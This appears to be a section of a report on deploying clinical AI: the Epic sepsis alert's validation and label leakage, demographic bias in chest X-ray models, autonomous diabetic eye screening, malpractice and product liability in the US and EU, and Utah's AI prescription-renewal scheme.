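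The stroke software could help patients more directly than the chest X-ray software. Thrombectomy was already a proven treatment, and doctors were giving it to far fewer than the estimated 15% of stroke patients who could have it. A doctor who learns of a blockage can call an ambulance within minutes, whereas a patient whose chest X-ray is reported earlier still has to wait for the next step.

The chest software rollout looks slow mainly when compared with its own timetable, which allowed one month between signing contracts and using the software on patients. About a year after the first trust switched it on, the software had reached 43 of its 66 trusts. Stroke software took three years to spread from five to 56 of the 81 comparison hospitals.

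For chest X-rays, a later randomised trial found that the software did not speed up diagnosis, which was its main purpose. For stroke, a later observational study found a benefit of uncertain size. It is now too late for a randomised comparison in England because every stroke centre has the software. In breast screening, the NHS is running the EDITH trial before deciding whether to adopt AI.

NHS England could still get better evidence about AI chest software by drawing lots for the order in which the remaining trusts install it. About half of England's trusts did not have it in June 2026, and they can't all install it at once, so those still waiting would provide a fair comparison group each year until 2029. Trusts that weren't technically ready would miss their turn, as the first rollout showed. The comparison could still include the accuracy of the reports and the CT scans that follow,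 which LungIMPACT could not test because both of its groups had the AI.

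## Systems that proved less accurate outside their test data

The chest X-ray software in English hospitals changed little for patients because the steps after the report stayed slow. Other systems have fallen short because they were less accurate on a hospital's own patients than in their developers' tests. The best-documented case is a sepsis alert that hundreds of American hospitals installed before outside researchers had properly tested it.

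### The Epic sepsis alert

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the body's organs. About one in three people who die in an American hospital has it. Early antibiotics save lives, but doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing.

Epic Systems sells the electronic record software that more than half of US hospitals use. In 2018 it released the Epic Sepsis Model, a formula that calculates a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes using data already in a patient's record. Epic suggested an alert threshold between 5 and 8.

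Researchers at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis prediction model on 38,455 stays in their own hospital, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. They found an AUC of 0.63, below the 0.76 to 0.83 that Epic had reported (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*).

The model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 sepsis cases, or 67%. It raised an alert in 6,971 stays, 18% of the total, but only 843 of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one case. Doctors had already given most of the 843 prompt antibiotics. The remaining 183 made up only one in every 38 patients flagged.

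### Why Epic's own figure was higher

University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives two reasons for the lower accuracy, both about how Epic defined a case. Epic counted patients whom hospitals billed as having sepsis, and billing practices vary between hospitals and departments. It also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics, so the model learned to predict when doctors would recognise sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, said that Epic's analysis was not wrong but used a definition that matters less to patients.

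A later study supports the first explanation. It defined sepsis by billing codes, as Epic had, and found an AUC of 0.83, the top of Epic's range.

The second problem is a form of label leakage, in which a model's input data already contain a clue to the answer. Epic's formula used antibiotic orders as an input. If a doctor suspects sepsis and orders antibiotics, the score rises, and the model appears to have predicted sepsis that the doctor already suspected.

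Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much of the model's accuracy came from such cases. They took 77,582 Michigan hospital stays, 4.9% of them with sepsis, and successively removed the later scores:

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
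| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Only those before any sign that doctors suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

An AUC of 0.47 is slightly worse than guessing. In the last row, 5% of flagged patients had sepsis, about the same share as among all patients, so an alert at that stage did not help staff identify who had sepsis.

The result depends partly on what counts as a sign that doctors suspected sepsis. Kamran and colleagues included orders for a lactate blood test, which were the first sign in 47% of sepsis cases. When they removed only the scores that came after an order for antibiotics or fluids, the AUC was 0.55. That is still very poor, and it leaves little doubt that the model's scores mostly reflected what doctors already suspected.

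Accuracy also differed between hospitals. *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, cancer patients and patients with several illnesses. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 patients or stays and found an average AUC of 0.65. Staff at one large health system acknowledged only 13% of the alerts in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, a commentary that attributes the low rate to staff workload as well as the model.

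### The second version

Epic began work on a new model in February 2021, a few months before the Michigan study came out, and released it in 2022. It replaced the formula with a large set of decision trees and let each hospital retrain the model on its own past patients. Epic also adopted Sepsis-3, an international definition that requires a suspected infection and signs of organ damage. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, in *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*, that this definition did not exist when it built the first model.

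Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. The old model ran silently on the same patients, so the comparison is a fair one. The new model's AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The researchers then set each site's threshold so that the new model caught 60% of cases:

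| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed to catch 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Flagged patients who developed sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Median warning before sepsis | 7.3 hours | 10.3 hours | 1.9 hours | 4.2 hours |
| Sepsis cases left out of the test | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The thresholds differ so much that Michigan would have missed many more cases if it had used Emory's score of 37. The last row covers patients who met the sepsis criteria in their first hour, before a blood count was available. Epic advises against relying on the score at that stage, so the model gives no usable warning for nearly a third of sepsis cases at Michigan.

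Leakage is a much smaller problem in the new version. Its AUC fell only to between 0.80 and 0.90 when measured against the first sign that doctors suspected sepsis. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) found that, under the Sepsis-3 definition, removing scores after orders for antibiotics or blood cultures did not lower the AUC, but removing those after a lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

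Dutta and colleagues ran the sepsis model silently for more than five months at nine Mass General Brigham hospitals. They scored the same predictions against three official definitions of sepsis and got AUCs of 0.85, 0.89 and 0.94. A published accuracy figure for a sepsis alert is therefore hard to interpret without the definition used.

The mix of patients matters as much. Two-thirds of the visits in that study were by people who went home from the emergency department, and most of them were easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. The AUC was 0.75 among people admitted from the emergency department, whom ward staff have to monitor.

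### Counting patients or counting alerts

Most of these figures are based on one score per patient, the highest before sepsis or discharge, but a nurse on a ward sees every alert. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026) compared evaluation per patient with evaluation per prediction on 31,951 stays at three hospitals near Boston, using the new model without local retraining. Per patient, the AUC was 0.86, with six false alerts for every true one. Per prediction, where a score counted as right only if sepsis followed within eight hours, the AUC was 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one.

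The per-patient method overstates the model's accuracy in two ways. For a patient who develops sepsis, it uses only the eight hours before onset, which leaves out any false alerts earlier in the stay. Patients without sepsis also leave sooner, after a median of 4.7 hours compared with 6.8 days for those with sepsis, so they have less time to set off an alert.

The other two studies found smaller gaps. In the four health systems, the AUC per prediction was 0.75 to 0.85 over 12 hours, and at Mass General Brigham it was 0.84 over eight hours. Retraining probably explains part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated accuracy for each hour of the stay and averaged the results, which is a harder test because it compares patients who have been in hospital equally long. Despite the smaller gaps, staff at the four health systems would have had to respond to 21 to 35 alerts to catch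 one case within 12 hours.

Hospitals can mute the alert for a patient for several hours after it first goes off. Wong and colleagues recommend this because it greatly reduces the number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated muting for eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.53. A false alarm soon after admission can silence the alert that would have come just before sepsis began, so muting needs testing like any other part of the system.

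None of these studies measured whether patients did better. A before-and-after study of Epic's alert found 44% lower odds of dying of sepsis in hospital, but it identified patients from billing codes, and a hospital that looks harder for sepsis also finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, a systematic review, finds the same weakness in studies of rival alerts. In one, deaths were 18.7% lower among patients whose alerts staff confirmed within three hours, but staff may respond faster when a patient is more obviously ill or the ward is better staffed.

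By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, and more than 100 organisations were still using the old one.

### Chest X-ray models and under-served patients

An average can also hide large differences between groups of patients. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained models on three public collections totalling 707,626 chest X-rays. They measured underdiagnosis, meaning how often a model gave someone who was ill the label "no finding", which indicates that the X-ray shows no disease.

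In the collection with the fullest patient data, from a Boston hospital, the underdiagnosis rate was higher for women, people under 20, Black and Hispanic patients, and people on Medicaid, the public insurance for Americans on low incomes. It was often higher still for people in two of these groups, such as Hispanic women. The groups with more underdiagnosis had fewer errors of the opposite kind, in which the model reports disease in a healthy person. If the models had simply been less accurate on these patients' X-rays, both kinds of error should have been more common.

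In one of the three collections, underdiagnosis was instead more common in men and in people over 80. But that collection came from a research hospital that selects its patients, and its test set had only 37 healthy X-rays from people over 80.

### Is the fault in the models or in the labels?

Seyyed-Kalantari and colleagues suggest that the models learned the bias from medical records. Software took most of the labels from radiologists' reports. If radiologists had missed disease more often in Black patients, they would have recorded some of those patients' abnormal X-rays as normal, and the models would have learned to do the same.

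Bernhardt, Jones and Glocker (2022), in *Potential sources of dataset bias complicate investigation of underdiagnosis*, argue that the 2021 experiment can't show this. Their main objection is that the test data came from the same records as the training data. If those records wrongly label some sick Black patients as healthy, a model that has learned the mistake will match the labels and look fair, while a model that correctly detects the disease will differ from them and look biased. The 2021 study's interpretation assumes that the test labels are right, but in that case the training labels should be right too.

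They also offer a simpler explanation, which is that healthy X-rays are more common in some groups than in others. In one of the collections, 9% of Black women over 40 had no finding, compared with 21% of those under 40. A model that can recognise a young patient from an X-ray will lean towards "no finding", and with a single threshold for everyone, it will wrongly clear more of the young people who are ill. An invented example of 1,000 X-rays from each age group shows the effect:

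| | Older patients | Younger patients |
|---|---|---|
| Ill | 900 | 800 |
| Ill but cleared by the model | 90 (10%) | 120 (15%) |
| Healthy and cleared by the model | 60 of 100 | 140 of 200 |
| Share of cleared patients who are ill | 90 of 150 (60%) | 120 of 260 (46%) |

The model performs worse for younger patients by the measure used in the 2021 study. But in that study's data, the women and younger people whom the model cleared were less likely to be ill than the men and older people it cleared.

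The remedy depends on the cause. Developers can correct for different rates of disease by changing thresholds or reweighting the training data, but if the labels are wrong, someone has to read the X-rays again. In either case, a sick person sent home because of the model's error is harmed, and Bernhardt and colleagues themselves say that the objection doesn't show the models are fair.

Two later studies looked for bias in the labels. In *Improving the Fairness of Chest X-ray Classifiers* (2022), a radiologist checked the software's labels against the written reports and found them equally accurate across sexes and ethnic groups, though not across ages. The radiologist did not see the X-rays, so this check could not detect racial bias in the reports themselves. *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) found that its model's accuracy differed by race, although radiologists disagreed with one another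 about equally often for every group. Similar rates of disagreement do not rule out biased labels, because radiologists can agree and still make the same mistake.

### Models that learn from images and text

Newer models learn by matching X-rays with the text of their reports, without disease labels. Yang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging*, tested one of these models, CheXzero, on five X-ray collections from the US, Spain and Vietnam. On 666 X-rays for which radiologists had established the correct answers, it was about as accurate as three other radiologists, or more accurate. But how often it missed disease varied more between demographic groups than it did for the radiologists, especially between white men and Black women.

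This is stronger evidence against the model than the 2021 study provided, because the test labels did not come from routine reports and the radiologists read the same images. If Black women's X-rays had just been harder to read, the radiologists should have shown a similar gap. However, the groups are small once the 666 images are divided by race and sex, and CheXzero again used one threshold for everyone. On a Spanish collection, the gap between men and women exceeded 5 percentage points for 31 of 48 findings.

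The model's internal data from the X-ray alone could be used to identify Black patients with an AUC of 0.78, while the radiologists did barely better than chance. The model could therefore use race as a shortcut in diagnosis, though this doesn't prove that it does.

Models that write in sentences can pick up the same cues from text. *FairLLaVA* (2026) gives examples in which a report-writing model mentioned a finding for a patient from one group and left it out for a patient from another. The researchers chose these examples to illustrate the problem, so the examples do not show how common it is. *Hearsay* (July 2026) covers a different failure, in which a technical fault stops the X-ray from reaching the model. Models often produce a diagnosis anyway, and the paper found that this diagnosis varied with the patient's demographic details. A hospital can prevent this error with a simple check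 that an image has arrived.

More balanced training data would not solve every such problem. In Maputo, tuberculosis software missed half the cases among people with advanced HIV, largely because these patients' X-rays can look normal.

### DERM and darker skin

DERM, made by the British company Skin Analytics, has kept its accuracy in clinical use better than Epic's first model did, at least on average. NHS hospitals use it for patients GPs have urgently referred with suspected skin cancer. Staff photograph the mole or mark through a magnifying lens, and the software sorts it by how likely it is to be cancer, so that people with harmless marks don't take up urgent dermatology appointments.

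Thomas, Hyde and colleagues (2023), some of them employed by the company that makes DERM, reported the system's results at two NHS hospitals in *Real-world post-deployment performance of a novel machine learning-based digital health technology for skin lesion assessment*. DERM's sensitivity for melanoma, the most dangerous common skin cancer, was at least 95%. An early version cleared fewer than half of the harmless marks and a later one about 70%, which left dermatologists with considerably fewer patients to see.

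In May 2025 NICE recommended DERM for three years on condition that hospitals collect more evidence. One gap NICE identified was evidence of DERM's accuracy in people with black or brown skin. These patients rarely get skin cancer, so even a study of thousands may include only a handful of cancers among them. If DERM caught all ten cancers in such a group, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity would still extend down to 69%. It would have to catch 72 out of 72 for the lower limit to reach 95%.

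Melanoma in people with dark skin appears more often on the palms, the soles or under the nails, so a system's good results on white patients' backs and legs are a poor guide to its accuracy for them. Its average accuracy is also a poor guide, because people with dark skin contribute almost nothing to it. Until hospitals have pooled enough cases to test the systems on this group, having a dermatologist review these patients' images is the safer choice.

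### Local validation, step by step

Wong and colleagues advise hospitals that install the new sepsis model to test it on their own patients. The work at Mass General Brigham shows what this involves:

1. Staff match each input the model expects to the right field in the hospital's records. A blood test stored under an unexpected name would otherwise look like a missing result.
2. If the model allows it, they retrain it on past patients. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 visits from early 2023.
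3. They run the model silently on new patients.
4. They decide what counts as a case and check by hand that the computer applies the definition correctly. Dutta and colleagues reviewed 35 randomly chosen records.
5. They measure accuracy, including accuracy before doctors have begun treatment.
6. They choose a threshold by working out how many alerts staff can handle. At a score of 9, the model caught 82% of cases but flagged 21% of all visits, and about nine flagged patients had to be checked for each case.
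7. They repeat the analysis for different groups of patients and parts of the hospital.
8. After switching the system on, they keep measuring its accuracy, the number of alerts and what staff do about them.

The best alert threshold can differ between groups of patients. For patients admitted from the emergency department, the best-balanced threshold was 18 rather than 9. In Tuttle and colleagues' study, a threshold of 25 wrongly flagged less than 1% of patients under 34 who did not have sepsis, but 32% of those over 69. Accuracy was similar across racial groups in all three studies of the new model, although they could measure it only for sepsis that doctors had recognised and treated.

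That limit becomes more serious once the alerts are live, because they can change which patients count as cases. Sepsis-3 counts a patient as a case only if doctors order cultures and antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to order both can therefore turn the patient into a case, and would then count as correct. An alert that leads to treatment before any organ damage can prevent a case, and would then count as a false alarm. Wong and colleagues looked for the first effect by comparing sepsis rates before and after the new model was introduced, and found no change.

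Monitoring has to cover the threshold as well as the AUC, because the NHS mammogram software began flagging far too many women while its AUC stayed at 0.98. Mass General Brigham calculated accuracy weekly and found no drift, but it did so for less than six months. Someone also needs the authority to reset the threshold or turn the system off.

### Which hospitals can do this

Many hospitals use predictive models without testing them on their own patients. Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues analysed a 2023 national survey in *Current use and evaluation of artificial intelligence and predictive models in US hospitals* (*Health Affairs*, 2025). In the survey, 65% of hospitals used predictive models, and 79% of those got them from their electronic records supplier. Of the hospitals with models, 61% had tested them for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias. The hospitals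 reported on themselves and may have counted a brief check as a test, so the true testing rates are probably lower.

Hospitals were more likely to have done local tests if they had high profit margins, belonged to a larger group or had built their own models. Such hospitals can pay for analysts who know both the records system and the statistics. Poorer hospitals often get a model as part of their records software and have nobody on staff whose job is to check it.

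Besides the cost, small hospitals have too few patients to test a model reliably. The Mass General Brigham study included two small rural hospitals, which together had 102 sepsis cases in five and a half months, or about 51 each. If a model caught 60% of the cases at one of them, the confidence interval would run from about 47% to 73%. The hospital would need several years to tell a useful alert from a poor one, and the software would probably have changed by then.

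Small hospitals could avoid this problem by testing together. The four health systems in the 2026 study each ran the same analysis on their own records and shared only the results, so no patient data left any site. Twenty rural hospitals could do the same if the supplier or a public body provided the analysis software and a few specialists to run it. Each hospital would still need to set its own thresholds, but it could base them on the number of alerts, which it can count in weeks rather than years.

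## Eye screening without a doctor, and liability for wrong diagnoses

Autonomous diagnostic systems give a result without a clinician checking the case first, whereas a nurse who gets a false sepsis alert can examine the patient and dismiss it. The first autonomous system the FDA authorised looks for eye disease in people with diabetes. Its maker accepts liability for its errors, which is rare. For nearly every other system, it is much less clear who would pay for a missed diagnosis.

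### A camera in the family doctor's office

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the small vessels at the back of the eye caused by years of high blood sugar. The vessels can leak or grow fragile new branches that bleed. The review *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* reports that the disease affects a third of people with diabetes and that systematic screening prevents 95% of the vision loss. Patients often notice nothing until the damage is severe, so specialist societies recommend an eye examination every year. More than half of patients miss it, according to *Autonomous AI-driven point-of-care screening for diabetic retinopathy* (Dvey-Aharon, Livne and colleagues, 2026).

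The FDA authorised IDx-DR in April 2018. A clinic staff member takes two photographs of each eye with a retinal camera, and the software prompts them to retake any that aren't clear enough. Once the images are clear enough, it reports either that the patient has more than mild retinopathy and should see an eye specialist, or that they don't and should repeat the test in 12 months. The company, now called Digital Diagnostics, has renamed the product LumineticsCore.

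The result covers one disease at one level of severity. The software does not screen for glaucoma or tumours, and the authorisation excludes people with symptoms such as blurred vision.

### The trial in primary care

The FDA based its decision on a trial described in *Pivotal trial of an autonomous AI-based diagnostic system*. The trial enrolled 900 people with diabetes and no history of retinopathy at primary care clinics. Clinic staff took the photographs for the software after standardised training. For the much stronger reference standard, certified photographers took wide stereoscopic images and a scan of the retina's layers, and experts at a reading centre in Wisconsin graded them.

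Sensitivity was 87.2% (95% confidence interval 81.8 to 91.2%) and specificity 90.7% (88.3 to 92.7%). The software could read the photographs of 96.1% of participants. The table applies these results to 1,000 people with readable photographs, 238 of whom have the disease, the same share as in the trial.

| | Sent to a specialist | Told to return in a year |
|---|---|---|
| More than mild retinopathy | 208 | 30 |
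| Mild or no retinopathy | 71 | 691 |

About three-quarters of the people sent to a specialist have the disease, as do 4% of those told to return in a year. In a clinic where only one patient in ten has it, about half the referrals would be false alarms. These are tolerable because they lead to an examination the patient should have had anyway.

The estimated sensitivity exceeded the 85% goal the investigators had set. But its confidence interval extends below 85%, so the system would have failed the stricter rule that Korevaar and colleagues recommend.

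The trial measured accuracy only. It did not follow patients to see whether they kept their sight, and it did not compare the software with an eye specialist.

### Google's system in Thailand

Google tested similar software in Thailand from 2018, when the country had far too few eye specialists for its millions of people with diabetes. In the main prospective study, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022, the software read photographs from 7,651 patients at nine primary care sites. Its sensitivity for sight-threatening retinopathy was 91.4% and its specificity was 95.4%. Retina specialists reading the same cases had a sensitivity of 84.8% and almost the same specificity.

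Getting readable images was a bigger problem in the clinics than accuracy. Beede and colleagues, a Google team, observed nurses using the software at 11 Thai clinics and reported in 2020 that it had rejected 393 of 1,838 images, or 21%, as too poor to grade. Nurses often took the photographs in rooms they could not darken. The study's rules required them to refer patients with unreadable images to a specialist, even when a nurse could see that the readable part of the eye looked healthy, and some of those patients had to take a day off work to travel. Slow internet connections also made patients wait longer.

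An accuracy figure that leaves out unreadable images makes a system look more useful than it is. The American trial avoided this by reporting the share of patients with readable images alongside sensitivity. Images were unreadable for 3.9% of patients in that trial, while 21% of images were unreadable in the Thai clinics. The two figures are not directly comparable because one counts people and the other counts images, but trained operators in a trial are likely to take better photographs than busy nurses in a bright room.

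### Few patients get the test

Digital Diagnostics reports that more than 1,000 clinics have its system. A rival system, EyeArt, followed with FDA clearance in 2020. Dvey-Aharon and colleagues tested another, AEYE-DS, on more than 1,200 patients in three studies, though several of them work for its maker. Clinics have been able to bill for the test under its own code since 2021, but fewer than 5% of Americans with diabetes had an AI eye screening between 2019 and 2023, according to *Artificial Intelligence in Diabetic Retinopathy and Diabetic Macular Edema*.

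That review also reports that people who had the AI test were more likely to see an eye specialist and to have a confirmed diagnosis, and suggests that the software finds unrecognised disease. This is plausible, but clinics may have offered the test mainly to people who had missed their yearly examination, who are more likely to have untreated disease.

A positive result helps only if the patient then sees a specialist. *The Role of Artificial Intelligence in the Diagnosis and Management* describes a randomised trial in Rwanda called RAIDERS. Of 827 people screened, 275 needed a referral. Some got the software's result immediately, while the others waited until a person had graded the images. Of those who got the result immediately, 51.5% went to their appointment, compared with 39.6% of those who waited (p = 0.048).

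The software gives an immediate answer, which a remote human reader can't easily match, but nearly half of the patients it referred still did not see a specialist. If the software catches 87 of 100 people with retinopathy and 51.5% of those attend, only 45 reach a specialist. Raising the software's sensitivity to 97% would increase that number to 50, whereas raising attendance to 70% would increase it to 61. *Referral uptake after diabetic retinopathy screening with artificial intelligence-assisted care pathways* notes that low attendance is a problem in eye screening generally.

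### One missed diagnosis in an American court

Suppose a 58-year-old woman with diabetes has her eyes photographed at a family clinic. She has retinopathy that needs treatment, but nobody finds it. Eight months later a vessel bleeds, and she loses most of the sight in one eye.

In the United States she could sue for malpractice or product liability. For malpractice, she would have to prove that a clinician fell below the standard of a reasonably careful colleague and that this caused her to lose her sight. For product liability, she would have to prove that a defect in the software's design, manufacture or warnings caused the harm. Either way, she would need evidence that treatment eight months earlier would have saved her sight.

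A missed diagnosis alone doesn't prove that the system was defective or the doctor negligent. A system with 87% sensitivity misses 13 of every 100 cases even when it works as its maker described, and careful doctors miss cases too.

When the software makes a wrong diagnosis and no doctor has read the photographs, the patient has little basis for a claim against a doctor unless the clinic misused the system. The clinic might have tested her despite blurred vision, which the authorisation excludes, or failed to pass on the result. Otherwise her claim is against the maker. She would need experts to examine the software, and in many states she would also have to show that a safer design was feasible. American courts have not always treated software as a product.

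Federal law blocks most state-law claims over the design of devices that passed the FDA's most demanding review, but generally not claims over devices cleared through the 510(k) route. IDx-DR came through a third route, De Novo, for new kinds of device with low or moderate risk, and whether federal law blocks claims over De Novo devices is less settled.

Digital Diagnostics simplifies this for the clinic by accepting liability. *Artificial intelligence in retinal care* describes the company as taking on contractual liability in place of clinicians and calls this exceptional. The arrangement makes sense because a family doctor can't check a reading of the retina and shouldn't have to insure against it, while the maker can spread the cost of errors over every test it sells. But such a contract mainly settles whether the maker or the clinic pays, and the patient may still have to prove that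 somebody owes her compensation.

When the software only advises, the doctor makes the decision. If the software wrongly reports no disease and the doctor looks at the photographs and agrees, the malpractice claim is against the doctor, and the court would ask whether a careful colleague would also have accepted the result.

Research on automation bias could help either side in a lawsuit. In the mammogram experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, wrong suggestions often misled even the most experienced radiologists. The doctor's lawyer could argue that most careful doctors would have made the same mistake, and the patient's lawyer could reply that the danger was well known and the doctor should have guarded against it.

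A claim against the maker is harder to win when a doctor made the final decision, because the maker can point to the doctor's role. In many states the maker of a medical product can also meet its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. The patient may then face two defendants who blame each other.

If the software flags the disease and the doctor dismisses the warning as a false alarm, the maker bears little liability because its product was right. The doctor has to explain why they dismissed a correct warning that is on record.

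### What mock jurors thought

Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes a test of how jurors might react to such a record. Michael Bernstein, Grayson Baird and their colleagues asked more than 1,300 members of the public to judge two invented lawsuits. In one, a radiologist had missed bleeding in the brain. In the other, a radiologist had missed an abnormality in the chest, and the patient died after the delay. The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five versions. One did not mention AI. In the other four, the AI had either found the abnormality or missed it too, and participants either were or were not told how often the AI was wrong.

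AZmed's *AI radiology reduces errors and transparency reduces lawsuits*, a blog post by a company that sells radiology software, reports that 72.9% of participants judged against the radiologist when the AI had found what the radiologist missed. AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?* gives a figure of 56.3% for the brain-bleed case without AI, so the correct alert added about 17 percentage points. Telling participants the AI's error rate reduced this increase, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

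The error rate matters because a jury sees only the one alert that turned out to be right. In the LungIMPACT trial of chest X-rays, about four in five of the software's nodule reports were false alarms. A juror who knew this would have good reason to be more lenient toward a radiologist who dismissed an alert.

In a second experiment, described in Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*, 282 participants read about a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, the radiologist read it both before and after seeing the result. Nearly 75% of participants decided that the radiologist who read the scan once had failed the patient, compared with 53% for the radiologist who read it twice. The rate for a radiologist who had no AI was close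 to the latter, at 56.3%.

English hospitals already tell staff to read a chest X-ray before they look at the software's result. The experiment suggests that this order may also protect doctors in court. But it means reading some scans twice, and hospitals usually buy the software to save time.

These experiments show how people react to a short written summary. Real jurors hear expert witnesses from both sides and have to agree with one another, and the doctor's lawyer would bring up the AI's false alarms. Most malpractice claims also settle before trial. The percentages are therefore poor predictions of verdicts, but a radiologist who has read them may well order a CT scan for every AI alert. In LungIMPACT, that would have meant thousands of unnecessary scans in a service already short of CT capacity.

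No court seems to have ruled on a case in which an autonomous system missed a disease, and the nearest American decisions concern ordinary hospital software. In *Lowe v. Cerner* (2022), a woman had suffered brain damage after surgery, and her lawyers argued that a default setting in the hospital's ordering software had delayed the oxygen checks her surgeon wanted. A lower court dismissed her claim against the software's maker, but a federal appeals court revived it. The decision shows that a software company can face a jury over a patient's injury even when a doctor entered the order, but not how a jury would treat a diagnosis that the software itself got wrong.

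### The same patient in Europe

European Union law will soon make it easier to bring a claim against the maker. The new Product Liability Directive, 2024/2853, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It explicitly treats software as a product, including AI and programs that run on a company's servers. Liability is strict, so the patient does not have to prove that the maker was careless, but she still has to prove that the product was defective and that the defect caused her harm.

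Proving a defect in a neural network is difficult, and the directive helps patients in two ways. A court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the court can presume a defect or causal link that the patient has shown to be likely. The maker may then try to disprove it.

If the software decided alone, these rules could determine the outcome of the case. Even then, the system's 13% miss rate would be a strong defence for the maker, because a product is defective only if it is less safe than people are entitled to expect. A patient would have a better claim if the software missed far more cases in people like her than the maker had stated, or if an update had made it worse. The maker remains responsible for updates under its control.

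If the doctor followed wrong advice from defective software, the maker cannot reduce what it owes the patient by blaming the doctor. The directive does not help a patient whose doctor overruled correct advice, because the product was not defective. That patient would have to sue the doctor or the hospital under national law, which differs between member states.

In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, to make fault easier to prove in cases involving AI. It would have let courts presume, in some circumstances, that a person's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal. As a result, Europe has common rules for claims against makers of software but not for claims against the people who use it.

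Software placed on the market before the new directive starts to apply remains under the 1985 directive, which was not written with software in mind. Lawyers have long disagreed about whether the older directive covers software. For some years, two patients with the same injury could have different rights because their clinics bought their software at different times.

### Systems that regulators review, and systems that escape

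If a regulator has checked a device, a patient harmed by it at least has a public statement of what it should do, but many systems have no such statement. In the US, software that analyses medical images for diagnosis, including eye screening and mammogram products, always needs FDA review. Software that works from text and advises a professional can avoid review if the professional can check the basis of each recommendation.

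In January 2026 the FDA relaxed its guidance on this exemption. The 2022 version treated software as a device if it gave a single recommendation instead of a list of options. Under the new version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its rules against such software when only one option is clinically appropriate and the other conditions are met. An LLM that reads a patient's notes and gives the doctor one diagnosis with reasons may therefore not need FDA review.

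The exemption assumes that doctors who can see the reasons will catch the mistakes. The trials with doctors only partly support this, because some doctors accepted an LLM's wrong diagnosis even after reading its reasoning.

Epic's first sepsis alert also reached hundreds of hospitals without FDA clearance. Chatbots for the public can't use the exemption for software that advises health professionals, but a product is a medical device only if its maker intends a medical use. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not meant for diagnosis, which keeps it from being regulated as a device however people use it.

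The EU is stricter about software for doctors. Under its medical device regulation, software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment decisions is at least class IIa, and higher if an error could cause serious harm or death. From class IIa upwards, an independent body must assess the product before the maker can apply the CE mark. That is why the LLM system Prof. Valmed needed its CE mark. WHO's approvals of tuberculosis software guide what health programmes buy but do not license sales.

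The EU's AI Act classes these devices as high-risk and will require makers to manage risks throughout the product's life, check the quality of their training data, keep logs and design the system so that people can oversee it. These duties were due to apply to devices from August 2027, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing them to August 2028. Once they apply, they will also matter in court, because the new liability directive lets a judge presume that a product is defective if it breaches a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the patient's injury.

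### Utah's prescription renewals

Utah is testing another approach, in which a system qualifies for independence in stages under state supervision. A 2024 law lets the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy temporarily waive particular rules for a company. Utah officials describe the resulting agreement with the company Doctronic as the first state-approved scheme to let AI legally take part in prescription renewal decisions, according to Medical Economics (2026). It began in January 2026.

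Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out how a renewal works:

1. The patient proves their identity online and photographs the pill bottle or an old prescription label.
2. The software compares this with a national record of what pharmacies have dispensed. If it finds a newer prescription with a different dose, it passes the case to a doctor.
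3. It asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and whether the drug is working.
4. It renews the prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days or refers the patient to a doctor. It can't start a new drug or change a dose.

The list of about 190 drugs excludes controlled substances and injections. The software has to notice when a patient's condition has changed, which is a diagnostic judgement, though the task isn't diagnosis in the usual sense.

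A doctor checks the software's decisions less often as it handles more patients. In October 2026 the state began a similar scheme with Nolla Health for new acne prescriptions.

| | Doctronic, renewals | Nolla, acne |
|---|---|---|
| A doctor approves each prescription before it goes out | First 250 patients | First 100 patients |
| A doctor reviews each one afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Up to about the 500th |
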